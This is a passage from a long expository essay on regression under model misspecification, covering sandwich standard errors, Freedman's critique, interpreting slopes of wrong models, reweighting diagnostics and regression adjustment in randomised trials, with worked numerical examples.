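| Best line over the sample's x values | 0.035 | 99% | 99% | 95% |

To build the fixed-regressor interval, the analyst must estimate the noise separately from the nonlinearity, but a single residual contains both. An earlier version, *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates* (Abadie, Imbens and Zheng, 2011), pairs each case with the case whose x is nearest. Nearby cases have almost the same nonlinearity, so subtracting one residual from the other removes nearly all of it. Half the squared difference then estimates the noise variance.

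This works only if the mean and variance change smoothly with x. Kuchibhotla and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, no method can estimate the fixed-regressor variance consistently. If every case may have its own mean, scattered responses could be pure noise around a flat mean or a jagged mean with no noise, and the data look the same either way. Sandwich intervals are then still safe for the fixed-regressor target, but they are too wide.

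The fixed-regressor interval has the right coverage for its own target, and two members of the group, Brown and Buja, treat that target as well defined in their paper with Kuchibhotla. The claim in *Models as Approximations I* that theories with fixed regressors are "incapable of correctly accounting for misspecification" is therefore too strong. The criticism does apply to the usual standard error, which is wrong for both targets when the mean is curved.

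The choice of target depends on what the analyst wants to know. Abadie and colleagues favour the population line when the data are a random sample from a large population. If the data cover all 50 American states and the regressor is whether a state is on the coast, they think it more reasonable to hold the number of coastal states fixed than to imagine drawing a different number. For a survey of lottery winners used to estimate how people's earnings respond to unearned income, they see no strong reason to prefer either line, because neither the distribution of prizes in the sample nor the distribution among all winners has special importance.

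The fixed-regressor target is harder to compare across studies. Suppose two teams each draw 100 cases from the population in the table and compare their slopes using fixed-regressor standard errors. They will find a significant difference about 15% of the time. They are technically right, because their targets differ, but a reader would probably take the result as a failed replication. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions from the slope about cases outside the sample needs the larger standard error.

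When the sample is the whole population, as with the 50 states, there is no sampling error. The uncertainty about a policy's effect comes instead from not knowing what would have happened if different states had adopted it. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2020) developed standard errors for this situation and for samples that include a sizeable part of the population. These are generally smaller than the usual robust standard errors.

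## What the slope of a wrong line tells you

The sandwich formula gives a valid standard error for the slope of the best-fitting line through a curved relationship, but that doesn't make the slope worth estimating. David Freedman, the Berkeley statistician whose 1981 theorem justified the pairs bootstrap, made this point in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006).

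### Freedman's objection

Freedman argued that if the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and the sandwich will hardly change them. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the parameter that maximum likelihood estimates is probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". He saw no reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". The sandwich also doesn't correct bias, by which he meant the gap between what the estimator converges to and what the researcher wanted to know.

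A model can be wrong in one respect and right in another, whereas the first half of the dilemma treats wrongness as a single scale. The Poisson model for the doctor's visits estimates the true mean, which is what many analysts want, but its standard errors still badly need the sandwich correction.

But Freedman was mainly concerned with yes-or-no responses, where the dilemma is much harder to escape. The probability of a yes fixes the whole distribution of such a response, so if the cases are independent and the formula for that probability is right, the usual standard error is valid. If the formula is wrong, the meaning of its coefficients is in doubt. Only dependence between cases, such as pupils who share a school, can make the standard error wrong without casting doubt on what the coefficients mean.

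For a straight line fitted to a curve, the second half is the one that matters.

### An average over pairs of points

An analyst may miss flaws such as curvature, or tolerate them for the sake of a simple summary. *Models as Approximations I* argues that the slope of the best line then needs a new interpretation, though it is not wrong in itself. Textbooks interpret the slope as the average difference in Y between cases that differ by one unit in X and agree on everything else. That interpretation holds for the fitted line but not for the curve.

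The replacement starts from pairs. Draw two cases at random, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′). The line through them has slope b = (Y − Y′)/(X − X′). The population least-squares slope is a weighted average of these pairwise slopes:

β₁ = E[wb], with w = (X − X′)²/E[(X − X′)²].

This is because wb equals (X − X′)(Y − Y′)/E[(X − X′)²]. For two independent draws, the numerator averages 2Cov(X, Y) and the denominator is 2Var(X), so the mean of wb is the least-squares slope. The argument doesn't require the mean of Y given X to be linear. One historian traces the result to an 1841 article by Jacobi.

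The same formula works in a sample. Take three cases on the curve Y = X², at X = 0, 0.2 and 1.

| Pair | Slope | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The weighted average is (0.008 + 0.768 + 1)/1.68 = 1.057, which is also what least squares gives. The unweighted average would be 0.8.

In the population, the slope between two points on this curve is X + X′. If X is uniform on 0 to 1, replacing each X by 1 − X keeps the distance between the points the same and changes the slope from X + X′ to 2 − (X + X′). So each pair with a slope above 1 is matched by a pair with the same weight whose slope is equally far below 1, and the average is 1, as before.

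Squared distance is a sensible weight when the data are noisy, because noise in the two responses changes the slope between distant points much less than the slope between close ones. If the noise has constant variance, the variance of a pairwise slope is proportional to 1/(X − X′)². But a minority of pairs then has most of the influence. If X is normal, the 16% of pairs that lie more than two standard deviations of X apart carry 57% of the weight.

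With several regressors, the coefficient of X is a weighted average of pairwise slopes between Y and the residuals from a least squares regression of X on the other regressors. This interpretation avoids the phrase "holding the other regressors fixed", which would be true only if the mean were linear. Buja and colleagues admit in their rejoinder that the interpretation does not extend far beyond least squares.

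Nikki Freeman and five coauthors suggested in their 2019 comment reading the slope as the average effect over the observed regressor values. Buja and colleagues accept this as shorthand where "effect" is the right word. Otherwise they prefer "average difference in Y per difference in X", with "weighted" in front for more precision.

All this makes the slope a good descriptive statistic, and Freedman had already allowed that it could be one. The two sides therefore disagree less about the slope than about how often researchers want a description.

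### When the average misleads

If X is uniform on −1 to 1 and Y = X², the positive and negative slopes between pairs of points cancel and the least-squares slope is zero, although X determines Y completely. *Models as Approximations I* acknowledges that there is no overall direction in this case. The slopes cancel less as the distribution of X shifts away from zero. If X is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the least-squares slope is 2 and about 92% of pairs slope upwards, even though the curve is falling for the 16% of cases below zero.

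Comparing slopes between groups is riskier than interpreting a single slope. Berk and colleagues imagine a study in which the same curve relates income to education for men and women. Suppose the curve is X², women's education runs from 0 to 1 on some scale, and men's runs from 1 to 2. The fitted slopes are 1 for women and 3 for men. An analyst would probably report that education raises men's income three times as much as women's, even though the groups differ only in how much education they have.

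David Whitney, Ali Shojaie and Marco Carone made the most damaging objection in their comment, *Models as (Deliberate) Approximations*. They constructed a case in which linear adjustment for a nonlinear confounder reverses the sign of an effect. (A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the response.) A small version needs only two ingredients. Let W be standard normal, let U be independent of W with mean 0 and variance 1, and set

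X = W² + U, Y = X − 2W².

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the effect of X is +1. An analyst who knows that W is a confounder regresses Y on X and W. Because W is symmetric around zero, it is uncorrelated with W², and so with both X and Y. Including it changes nothing. The coefficient of X is

Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = (3 − 2 × 2)/3 = −1/3.

If U is normal, the sandwich standard error with 1,000 cases is about 0.057, so the estimate is nearly six standard errors below zero. The interval from −0.45 to −0.22 is valid for −1/3, and −1/3 is correct as a description, because cases with larger X tend to have smaller Y. But it is useless to someone deciding whether to raise X, and calling it "adjusted for W" makes it more misleading.

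Omitting the confounder does not avoid the problem. In a simulation in *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre-treatment variables* (2024), the true effect of a treatment is 0.5, and a regression that omits the confounder gives 0.60 on average. Adjusting for the confounder removes the bias, but the estimate then depends on the form of the adjustment. Linear adjustment works there only because the simulated relation is linear.

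The rejoinder calls the Whitney example "faulty analysis", given its causal purpose, and allows that some wrong models are simply misleading. It adds that diagnostics would expose the problem. In the small version, the same regression fitted only to cases with W close to any one value gives a coefficient near +1. The rejoinder also concedes that the curvature gets harder to find as the number of confounders grows, and that an analyst who finds it by looking at the data can no longer rely on the final standard errors as reported. The next section discusses that difficulty.

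This reply seems honest, and it amounts to conceding most of Freedman's point about causes. A slope can be well defined and have a valid confidence interval, yet have the opposite sign from the causal effect the study was meant to estimate.

### Choosing the target first

Another response to Freedman is to decide what to estimate before choosing a model. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion: "A significance test for the lasso"*, described a related attitude called "weak modeling", in which the analyst may use a model to construct a method but does not assume the model is true when interpreting the output or studying the method's properties.

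Econometricians have long used the average derivative, E[μ′(X)], which is the slope of the conditional mean averaged over the cases. It is close to what Freeman and coauthors described. For Y = X² and uniform X on 0 to 1, it equals the least-squares slope, 1. When the density of X rises steadily from zero at 0, the average derivative is 1.33 and the least-squares slope is 1.2. They differ because the least-squares slope counts the curve's slope at a given point in every pair of cases that straddles the point, and points in the middle have the most pairs around them. If X is normal, the two always agree. The average derivative is easier to interpret, but the analyst has to estimate the whole curve, and it is still zero for this parabola when X is distributed symmetrically about zero.

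Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Statistical Inference from a Predictive Perspective*, doubt that regression parameters should be the standard object of inference and argue that predictive quantities may be better. One such quantity is LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the loss of accuracy when the analyst removes a variable and predicts from the rest. For the symmetric parabola, the best prediction without X is the mean, 1/3, with an average squared error of 0.089. With X, the error is zero. LOCO therefore detects the relation that the slope misses, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether more X goes with more Y.

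LOCO also measures only how much a variable improves prediction beyond the others. In the confounded example, adding X to a flexible method that already uses W reduces the squared error by 1, the variance of U. If the standard deviation of U were 0.1, the reduction would be only 0.01, because W would predict X almost perfectly, but the effect of X would still be +1. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, define a version that does not depend on this correlation but has wider confidence intervals. In another article, *Feature Importance*, they argue that correcting for correlation introduces other biases, and they recommend a slightly modified LOCO. Squared-error importance also gives a score of zero to a regressor that affects only the spread of Y.

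### Keeping the coefficient and dropping the model

In *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020) look for quantities that equal the usual regression coefficient when the model is right and still measure the association between two variables, given the others, when it is wrong. Their article appeared with discussion in 2022.

For a mean on its ordinary scale, the calculation has three steps:

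1. Predict X from the confounders with any flexible method, and keep the residuals.
2. Do the same for Y.
3. Regress the second set of residuals on the first.

In the confounded example, the best prediction of X from W is W², and the best prediction of Y from W is −W². Both leave U as the residual, so regressing Y's residual on X's gives a slope of +1, the right answer.

Whitney and coauthors had made a similar proposal, and warned that the method of estimation matters. A simple plug-in estimate, which subtracts a flexible estimate of the confounder's contribution from Y and treats the rest as known, can inherit that estimate's error. Using both sets of residuals replaces the error with a product of two errors, so if each prediction is off by about 0.1, the bias is about 0.01. Buja and colleagues answer that the competing estimates are equivalent when the flexible methods are suitable, so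 the risk comes from pairing an estimate with an unsuitable method.

When X is a treatment that people either receive or don't, the estimand is a weighted average of the treatment's effects at each value of the confounders. The weight is π(1 − π), where π is the chance of treatment at that value. Suppose half of all patients have mild disease, a 50% chance of treatment and a benefit of 1 from it, and the other half have severe disease, a 10% chance and a benefit of 3. The weights are 0.25 and 0.09, so the estimand is 0.52/0.34 = 1.53, while the average benefit over all patients is 2.

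A health service thinking of treating everybody needs the figure of 2. Reid (2024), in *Models and parameters*, reports that Ding made a similar objection in the published discussion, arguing that the marginal effect may matter more for policy. Daniel objected that a richer model does not lead to a richer estimand, and Didelez that models can shape the meaning of an estimand even when analysts use them only as tools. The weights illustrate Didelez's point because they are the natural ones if the effect is the same for everyone, which is an assumption of the model that the method was supposed to do without.

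Reid and Heather Battey have worked from the other direction, asking when a parameter survives errors in the rest of the model. In one example, each of many matched pairs has its own unknown death rate λ. The treated member's survival time is exponential with rate λ/ψ and the control's with rate λψ, so ψ measures the treatment. The analyst assumes, wrongly, that λ varies between pairs according to a gamma distribution. The score for ψ is proportional to

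(y₁/ψ − ψy₂)/(y₁/ψ + ψy₂ + β),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two survival times and β belongs to the gamma distribution. At the true ψ, y₁/ψ and ψy₂ have the same distribution within each pair, so positive and negative scores cancel whatever the distribution of λ. The estimate converges to the true effect. Here the meaning of ψ does depend on the exponential part being right.

Survival data also show why an analyst might choose to estimate a different quantity. The Cox model assumes that a treatment multiplies the risk of death by the same factor at all times. Suppose it halves the risk in the first year and has no effect in the second. A one-year trial estimates a ratio of 0.5, and a two-year trial estimates something between 0.5 and 1 that depends on how many patients drop out and when. Whitney and coauthors propose averaging the log ratio over a fixed period, which here gives a ratio of 0.71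 over two years regardless of dropout. Buja and colleagues agree with the principle, which they regard as their own, but note that a single average over time is no longer available with several regressors.

Researchers now use flexible adjustment in ordinary applied work. *Glyph* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in clinical data that predict patients' outcomes, tests whether each association survives adjustment by fitting

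logit P(Y = 1 | T, W) = θT + r(W),

where T is the strength of the pattern, W the confounders, and r a function learned from the data. (The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)).) Its developers chose this because linear terms may miss nonlinear confounding, which is the Whitney problem. The model still gives everyone the same θ, so if the association differs between patients, the estimate is again some weighted average.

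### Description, prediction and cause

The candidates differ on the two hard cases. In the table, importance is the share of the variance of Y that the best prediction no longer explains when X is left out.

| Quantity | Y = X², X uniform on −1 to 1 | Y = X − 2W², adjusting for W |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares slope | 0 | −1/3 |
| Average derivative | 0 | +1 |
| Vansteelandt–Dukes coefficient | 0 | +1 |
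| Importance (LOCO) | 100% | 33% |

Flexible adjustment corrects a wrong formula for the confounders, but it doesn't help when the relation between X and Y changes direction. Any single signed average will hide that change, so a plot is better.

For description, the least-squares slope is often good enough. It is easy to compute, its confidence interval is valid in large samples, and it is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of points whatever the shape of the curve. The analyst should check that the relation is mostly increasing or mostly decreasing, and not compare slopes between groups whose regressors are distributed differently.

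An analyst who only wants to predict doesn't need to interpret the slope, because the predictions can be checked on new cases. Buja and colleagues say that their two articles were about scientific understanding, and that prediction usually relies on such checks instead. LOCO suits prediction because it measures how much worse the predictions become without a variable, but changing a variable that improves predictions can have no effect on the outcome.

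None of these quantities is enough to support a causal claim. The flexible methods recover the effect of X only if W contains every important confounder, and the data can't show whether it does. Buja and colleagues acknowledge this about their example of homelessness in Los Angeles. They call the share of vacant property a possible candidate for public intervention, but say that the data alone don't show its slope to be a causal effect. They add that such data may still be the most suggestive evidence available. A city that acted on the slope would be relying on linear adjustment for the other variables to get both the sign and the size of the effect right, and the sandwich standard error does not account for the risk that either is wrong.

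## Whether to repair a wrong model or keep it

Before acting on the slope for vacant property, the city might worry that a richer or more industrial mix of census tracts would have given a different one. Buja and coauthors address this concern in *Models as Approximations II* by calling a regression functional *well-specified* if its value depends only on how the response is distributed at each value of the regressors, and not on how often each value occurs.

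A least-squares slope is well-specified exactly when the conditional mean is a straight line. The errors can have unequal variances or a non-normal distribution, so a slope can be well-specified even when the normal linear model is false. Similarly, the coefficients of a Poisson regression are well-specified whenever its formula for the mean is correct.

In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no responses, by contrast, the coefficients are well-specified only if the model is correct. The model assumes that the logit of the probability of a yes follows a straight line, and that probability determines the whole distribution of the response. Suppose the chance of a yes is 10% at x = 0, 50% at x = 1 and 60% at x = 2. The logits are −2.20, 0 and 0.41. The slope is 2.20 in a population where x is always 0 or 1, and 0.41 in one where x is always 1 or 2.

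Even the average of Y can fail the definition. If the conditional mean of Y varies with the regressors, a different mix of regressor values can change the average.

### Stable slopes and causes

If X causes Y, and the analyst has the right set of regressors, Y should depend on X in the same way wherever the X values fall. A single number describing this effect should therefore be well-specified. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used a similar idea to search for causes, by looking for sets of regressors whose relation to the response stays the same across several data sources.

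A stable slope can still be non-causal. Let Y be the outdoor temperature and X the reading on a thermometer with normal errors. If temperatures are also normally distributed, the mean of Y given X is a straight line, so the slope is well-specified. But holding the thermometer in a warm hand raises the reading without changing the outdoor temperature.

A second data source would help here. If temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the slope from regressing temperature on the reading is 25/26, or 0.96. In a climate where temperature has a standard deviation of only 1 degree, the slope is 0.5. No rearrangement of the first data set could have shown this change.

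### The reweighting diagnostic

Most analysts have only one data set, so Buja and coauthors imitate other data sets by giving the cases unequal weights. If the weights depend only on the regressors, they change how much each regressor value counts but not the distribution of the response at that value. A well-specified slope should then stay the same, apart from sampling error.

1. Choose a variable Z, usually one of the regressors.
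2. Centre a bell-shaped curve at the first decile of Z, the value with a tenth of the cases below it. Give a case with value z a weight proportional to exp(−(z − ξ)²/(2γ²)), where ξ is the centre and γ is the standard deviation of Z.
3. Refit the regression with these weights and record the coefficient of interest.
4. Repeat this for the other eight deciles, and plot the nine coefficients against their centres.
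5. Draw 199 bootstrap samples of whole cases, repeat the calculation on each, and add the 199 curves to the plot in grey.
6. Subtract the coefficient at the left end from the one at the right end. The *tilt test* rejects if zero lies in the extremes of the bootstrap distribution of this difference.

Suppose Y = X², with X uniform on 0 to 1. A line fitted to the whole range has a slope of 1. A crude version of the method would fit one line to the lower half of the range and another to the upper half, giving slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. The bell curves overlap, unlike the two halves, so the fitted slopes differ less. In the population, the plotted slope rises from 0.69 at the first decile to 1.31 at the ninth.

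The plot is more useful when the overall slope hides the relation. For example, if X is uniform from −1 to 1, the overall slope is zero, but the plotted slope runs from −0.62 to 0.62.

Similarly, in the Los Angeles data, the share of minority residents had no significant slope overall. When Buja and coauthors gave more weight to tracts with shares near a chosen value, the slope was negative and significant around 20%, and positive and weakly significant around 80%.

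The group examined the slope for vacant property most closely, reweighting the tracts on each of the six regressors in turn. The slope stayed significant over most of each regressor's range but weakened in tracts with high incomes, few minority residents or little residential land. The tilt test gave p-values of 0.01 for the minority share and about 0.1 for the residential share. For income, the article gives 0.02 in one place and 0.04 in another.

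Buja's group concludes that if vacancy does cause homelessness, a single coefficient probably doesn't describe the effect. In the plots, the association appears strongest in tracts with many minority residents, where a city might want to act first.

This is a reasonable lead for further study but weak evidence by itself. The p-values are not adjusted for the number of tests. With 199 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for six tests at the 5% level would require 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so no result could have passed. The group describes these plots as "search expeditions".

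### Testing the standard error

A reweighting plot does not show whether the usual standard error is right. *Models as Approximations I* tests this separately with the RAV, the ratio of a slope's correct variance to the variance the usual formula gives.

The analyst estimates the ratio from the sample, then shuffles the squared residuals among the cases thousands of times and recalculates the ratio each time. If the original estimate falls outside the middle 95% of the recalculated ratios, the test rejects the usual standard error for that slope.

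For the homelessness data, the test rejected the usual standard error as too large for median income and residential land, and as too small for industrial land. For vacant property the estimated ratio was 2.07, which would make the usual standard error about 30% too small, but the test did not reject because the shuffled ratios ran from 0.48 to 3.85. A few extreme tracts can move the ratio far in either direction. So a failure to reject is a poor reason to trust the usual standard error, at least when the regressor has a long tail.

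### Davison's case for repair

Davison and colleagues think that an analyst who finds such faults should usually fix them. They argue that careful plots and standard tests should catch any large gap between model and data. Once the analyst has improved the fit, the remaining faults will be either irrelevant to the purpose or barely detectable from the data. They conclude that the theory of wrong models need not deal with faults that are easy to detect.

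They simulated such borderline faults in samples of 50, 100 and 200 cases, with X uniform on 0 to 10 and a curve in the mean, unequal variances, or both. They made the faults shrink as 1/√n, so that at every sample size a standard test would detect them only some of the time. In small samples, the sandwich standard error was slightly closer to the truth on average, but it varied so much more that the usual standard error had the smaller typical error in every set-up. They advise against the sandwich unless the analyst has decided to fit a visibly incorrect model.

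They also compared the RAV test with two older tests, one for unequal variances and one for curvature. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 samples in which each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Fault | Test | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal variances | Cook–Weisberg | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| Unequal variances | RAV | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Curvature | Tukey | 44 | 46 | 46 |
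| Curvature | RAV | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The RAV test's rejection rate near 5% was the right result here, although it makes the test look almost useless. The test detects errors in the usual standard error, and those errors were small. Buja and colleagues calculated that the true ratios at n = 50 were 1.04 with curvature and 1.09 with unequal variances, so the usual standard error was off by only 2% and 4.5%.

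The reply is convincing about the test. An analyst who wants to detect curvature should use Tukey's test or plot the residuals, but neither would show whether a particular standard error is wrong. The simulations support using the usual standard error when the faults are small, but not more widely, because the simulated faults shrink as the sample grows and so have less and less effect on the standard error. The doctor's visits, by contrast, have three times the Poisson variance however many people the analyst surveys.

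Davison and colleagues also prefer the fixed-regressor target, because they argue that no finite data set can estimate the population slope unless the relation is linear. This claim is too strong, since in the example with Y = X² the average of the estimates is exactly the population slope. Their argument works better for designed experiments, where the researcher chose the x values and there is no population of them to sample.

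Their example is Darwin's data on 15 pairs of maize plants, modelled with one parameter for each pair and one for the effect of fertilisation. Every parameter can be estimated in only about 9% of the pairs-bootstrap samples. Buja and colleagues agree that this bootstrap is not a natural choice for these data.

### Differing standard errors as a warning

King and Roberts (2015) made a similar case to political scientists in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. They found robust standard errors in 66% of the regression articles that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2009 to 2012.

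They regard a gap between robust and usual standard errors as evidence that some part of the model is wrong, and they ask why readers should then trust the parts that nobody has checked. They advise running the standard diagnostics, changing the model and comparing the standard errors again until the two roughly agree. They also provide a formal test of the gap, a version of White's information matrix test that uses a parametric bootstrap.

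They also argue that a robust standard error helps with only some quantities. Suppose a regression predicts a party's share of the vote, and the variance is 100 times larger in some districts than in others. The coefficients may be fine, but the model's estimate of the chance that the party wins a given district will be badly off.

King and Roberts reanalysed three published studies. In one, Eric Neumayer had found that a country's share of multilateral aid first falls and then rises with its population. The robust standard error for one of the population terms was 0.72, and the usual one was 0.37. After King and Roberts applied a transformation close to a logarithm to the aid shares, their test no longer rejected the model (p = 0.51), and the fitted share rose with population over the whole range.

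Tim Büthe and Helen Milner found that countries in international trade agreements attract more foreign investment. The robust standard error for membership in the world trade system was 0.41, while the classical one was 0.21. After King and Roberts removed a separate curved trend for each country, neither agreement variable was significant.

The last study, by Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, used Poisson regression for the number of conditions that the International Monetary Fund attaches to loans. The counts varied more than a Poisson model allows, and no loan had fewer than five conditions. A negative binomial model that starts at five brought the two standard errors closer together, from 6.28 and 3.73 to 6.76 and 6.06. This time the new model fitted Dreher and Jensen's theory better than their own model had.

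### Unspecified or misspecified?

Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"*, accepts King and Roberts's argument for models that specify the whole distribution of the response, as a Poisson model does. But he points out that many researchers who use least squares assume only a form for the mean, so unequal variances don't contradict their assumptions. He accuses King and Roberts of confusing a feature that a model leaves unspecified with one that it gets wrong.

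When a regressor takes only the values 0 and 1, the least-squares slope is the difference between two group means, and a straight line fits both means exactly. If the groups have different variances, the robust and usual standard errors generally disagree, even in huge samples, but the slope is still what the researcher wanted. An analyst who suspects a curved mean should therefore test for one directly instead of comparing standard errors.

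Aronow thinks the warning did not apply to Neumayer or to Büthe and Milner, because they had assumed neither normal errors nor constant variance. King and Roberts do limit their claim to fully specified models, but only in a footnote and some passing remarks that Aronow thinks a casual reader would miss.

In the aid study, King and Roberts's transformation is close to a log, and taking logs of the response can change what a slope describes. Their reversed finding may therefore come partly from estimating a different quantity. Even if the two standard errors agree, the new model may not estimate what the old one was meant to. Their trade example, however, shows that a gap between the standard errors can reveal a serious fault, in this case a poorly removed trend, which can bias the coefficient itself.

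### Modelling the variation directly

Gelman (2017), in *A debate about robust standard errors*, found the debate irrelevant to his own work. He prefers to model clustering and unequal variances directly and estimate uncertainty from that model. He objects that robust standard errors leave the estimate itself unchanged and so waste information.

Suppose two laboratories each measure the same quantity 100 times, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. The robust formula correctly gives a standard error of 0.158 for the plain average of all 200 readings. An analyst who models the two variances gives each reading from the more precise laboratory nine times the weight and gets a standard error of 0.095.

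When the true mean is curved, these weights also change the slope of the fitted line. If the noise grows with x, cases with low x get more weight, and the slope of the line fitted to Y = X² falls below 1. The reweighting diagnostic changes the slope in the same way, but here the analyst reports the reweighted slope as the answer. Modelling the variance is therefore safest when the model for the mean is right.

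Gelman also objected to a slogan that Aronow borrowed from the economist Charles Manski, that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. A very flexible model can give absurd results if it is fitted badly, as when people fit high-degree polynomials to a modest data set.

### Spanos's case for testing first

Aris Spanos, an econometrician at Virginia Tech, has argued for decades that analysts should test a model's assumptions before drawing conclusions from it. He distinguishes two faults covered by the phrase "all models are wrong". Every model omits much of how the world works, but its assumptions about the data, such as that the errors are independent and have equal variance, may be adequate and can be tested. A reported error rate of 5% is reliable only if these assumptions hold. If they fail, Spanos wants a new model and considers correcting the standard errors an inadequate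 fix.

An example Spanos published with the philosopher Deborah Mayo in 2004 shows the appeal of repairing a wrong model. They regressed the population of the United States on the number of pairs of shoes that Spanos's grandmother owned, and got an almost perfect fit because both had risen over time. Tests of the residuals showed that the model's assumptions failed. The standard sandwich formula would have offered little protection, because it assumes independent cases.

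Spanos argues that testing a model and then using it on the same data isn't circular, because the tests use the residuals. In a correct normal regression, the standardised residuals are independent of the estimates, so passing the tests doesn't distort the later inference. This argument doesn't cover a wrong model that passes by chance, or the replacement an analyst picks after a model fails.

Whether a test rejects a model depends on the sample size as well as on how wrong the model is. If the variance of some counts is 1.1 times their mean, the usual Poisson standard error is about 5% too small. A test on 100 people will rarely detect this, but a test on 10,000 will almost certainly reject the model.

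### The price of repair

Buja and colleagues call the rule of repairing every detectable fault "a recipe for reproducibility disasters". Two analysts who see the same curve may correct for it in different ways, and either might have chosen a different fix with a different sample. The final standard error does not account for that choice. Looking at a scatterplot before modelling causes the same problem if it influences the model.

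Suppose an analyst wants the slope of X adjusted for W, which has a correlation of 0.7 with X. The linear model containing both is correct, and the true coefficient of W is twice its standard error. The analyst keeps W only if its coefficient is significant at the 5% level. In large samples the analyst drops W about 48% of the time. The nominal 95% interval for the slope of X covers the true value only half the time in those cases, and 73% of the time overall.

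Buja and coauthors would instead treat the slope without W as a separate quantity, with no "omitted variable bias". But a reader who wanted the adjusted slope is misled under either description, and a sandwich standard error does not help, because it takes the selected model as given.

Buja and coauthors list several reasons to keep a model with known faults. The fault may not matter for the purpose. Colleagues may need a simple model, or one they can compare with earlier work. Researchers who fit thousands of regressions can't inspect each one. Researchers also increasingly preregister their analyses, publishing the plan before they see the data. If the planned model turns out to be wrong, they can explore others, but they should report the planned one with a standard error that allows for its faults.

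Analysts will also miss many faults. Ten regressors have 45 pairwise products, any of which might belong in the model, and analysts can't test them all with much power in a sample of ordinary size. Berk, Brown and colleagues had earlier concluded, more radically, that analysts should stop looking for a correct model and estimate the approximation instead.

I think the advice to keep a wrong model goes too far as a general rule. In the Whitney example, linear adjustment reversed the sign of an effect, and an analyst should look for and repair faults of that kind. The objection to repair is that it uses the same data twice, but an analyst with enough data can avoid this by splitting the sample at random. The analyst uses one half for plots, tests and changes to the model, and the other, unexamined half for the estimates and sandwich standard errors. These remain valid in large samples for the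 best approximation within the chosen model, even if the repair was a poor one. An equal split makes the standard errors about 41% larger than the full sample would give.

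## Using a wrong model to gain precision

Splitting a sample protects the final estimates from the effects of searching for a better model, but it makes the standard errors larger. In some studies, an analyst can make the standard errors smaller by using a model that may be badly wrong. This is safe when something other than the model, usually random selection, makes the estimate right on average.

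Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, retells an example from 1937, in which a researcher needed to know how large a plant's leaves were on average. Weighing a leaf takes much less time than measuring its area, so the researcher weighed them all and measured only a small sample. Suppose the sampled leaves weigh 2.0 grams on average, all the leaves together average 2.2 grams, and each extra gram goes with about 30 more square centimetres. The sampled leaves are a little too light, so the researcher adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 square centimetres to their average area. In general the estimate is

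sample mean area + q × (mean weight of all leaves − mean weight of sampled leaves).

If the sample is random, the bracket averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed q, whatever the true relation between area and weight. The choice of q affects only the variance, which is smallest when q is the population least-squares slope. The variance is then 1 − r² times that of the plain sample mean, where r is the correlation between area and weight. Using the line therefore reduces the variance even if the true relation is a curve, unless r is zero.

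### Baseline variables in randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance alone determines which patients get the drug, so even without a model, the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups (the trial's *arms*) is a valid estimate of the drug's average effect. The arms will still differ a little in characteristics such as age and severity. Regression on variables measured before treatment removes the part of the outcome that these variables predict.

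Suppose a blood-pressure trial has 100 patients in each arm and an outcome variance of 1. The difference in means has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. If blood pressure before treatment has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in both arms, with the same slope, a linear adjustment removes 0.5², or 25%, of that variance, which leaves 0.015. Without the adjustment, the trial would need about 133 patients per arm to reach the same variance.

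In observational data, linear adjustment for a confounder can reverse the sign of an effect, as we saw earlier. In a randomized trial, imbalances come only from chance and shrink as the trial grows. Estimating the slope from the same patients adds a small bias, which is also negligible in large samples.

### Freedman's warning and Lin's answer

Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, warned that randomisation doesn't justify the regression model, so we can't assume the model's usual guarantees hold. He assumed that each patient has a fixed response to each treatment and that random assignment is the only source of chance. Under these assumptions, he proved that adjustment can reduce precision as well as improve it, and that the loss can persist in large trials.

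The usual standard errors can also be too large or too small. In one of his examples, a trial compares treatments A and C, and half the patients get a third treatment, B. The true variance of the estimated difference is 6/n, and the usual formula gives 8/n. If responses to B vary less, the true variance is still 6/n, but the usual formula gives 5/n.

Lin showed that the loss of precision arises because the usual adjustment fits one slope for all patients. Suppose the outcome rises by 10 per unit of the baseline variable under treatment A and by 2 under treatment B, and by chance the baseline variable's mean in arm A is 1 below its mean for all patients.

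- If the arms are the same size, arm B is 1 above the overall mean. The ideal correction adds 10 to A's average and subtracts 2 from B's, a total of 12. The single slope is about 6, so the usual adjustment adds 6 and subtracts 6, which also makes 12.
- If arm A is nine times as large, arm B is 9 above the overall mean. The ideal correction adds 10 and subtracts 18, a total of 28. The single slope is now about 9.2, because most patients are in A, and the usual adjustment changes the difference by 92.

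Lin's remedy is to fit a separate line in each arm and compare the two lines at the average baseline value of all patients. An analyst can do this in one regression by adding a treatment–covariate interaction, which is the product of the treatment indicator and the centred baseline variable. Lin proved that in large samples this estimate is at least as precise as both the difference in means and the usual adjustment, even if neither line is correct.

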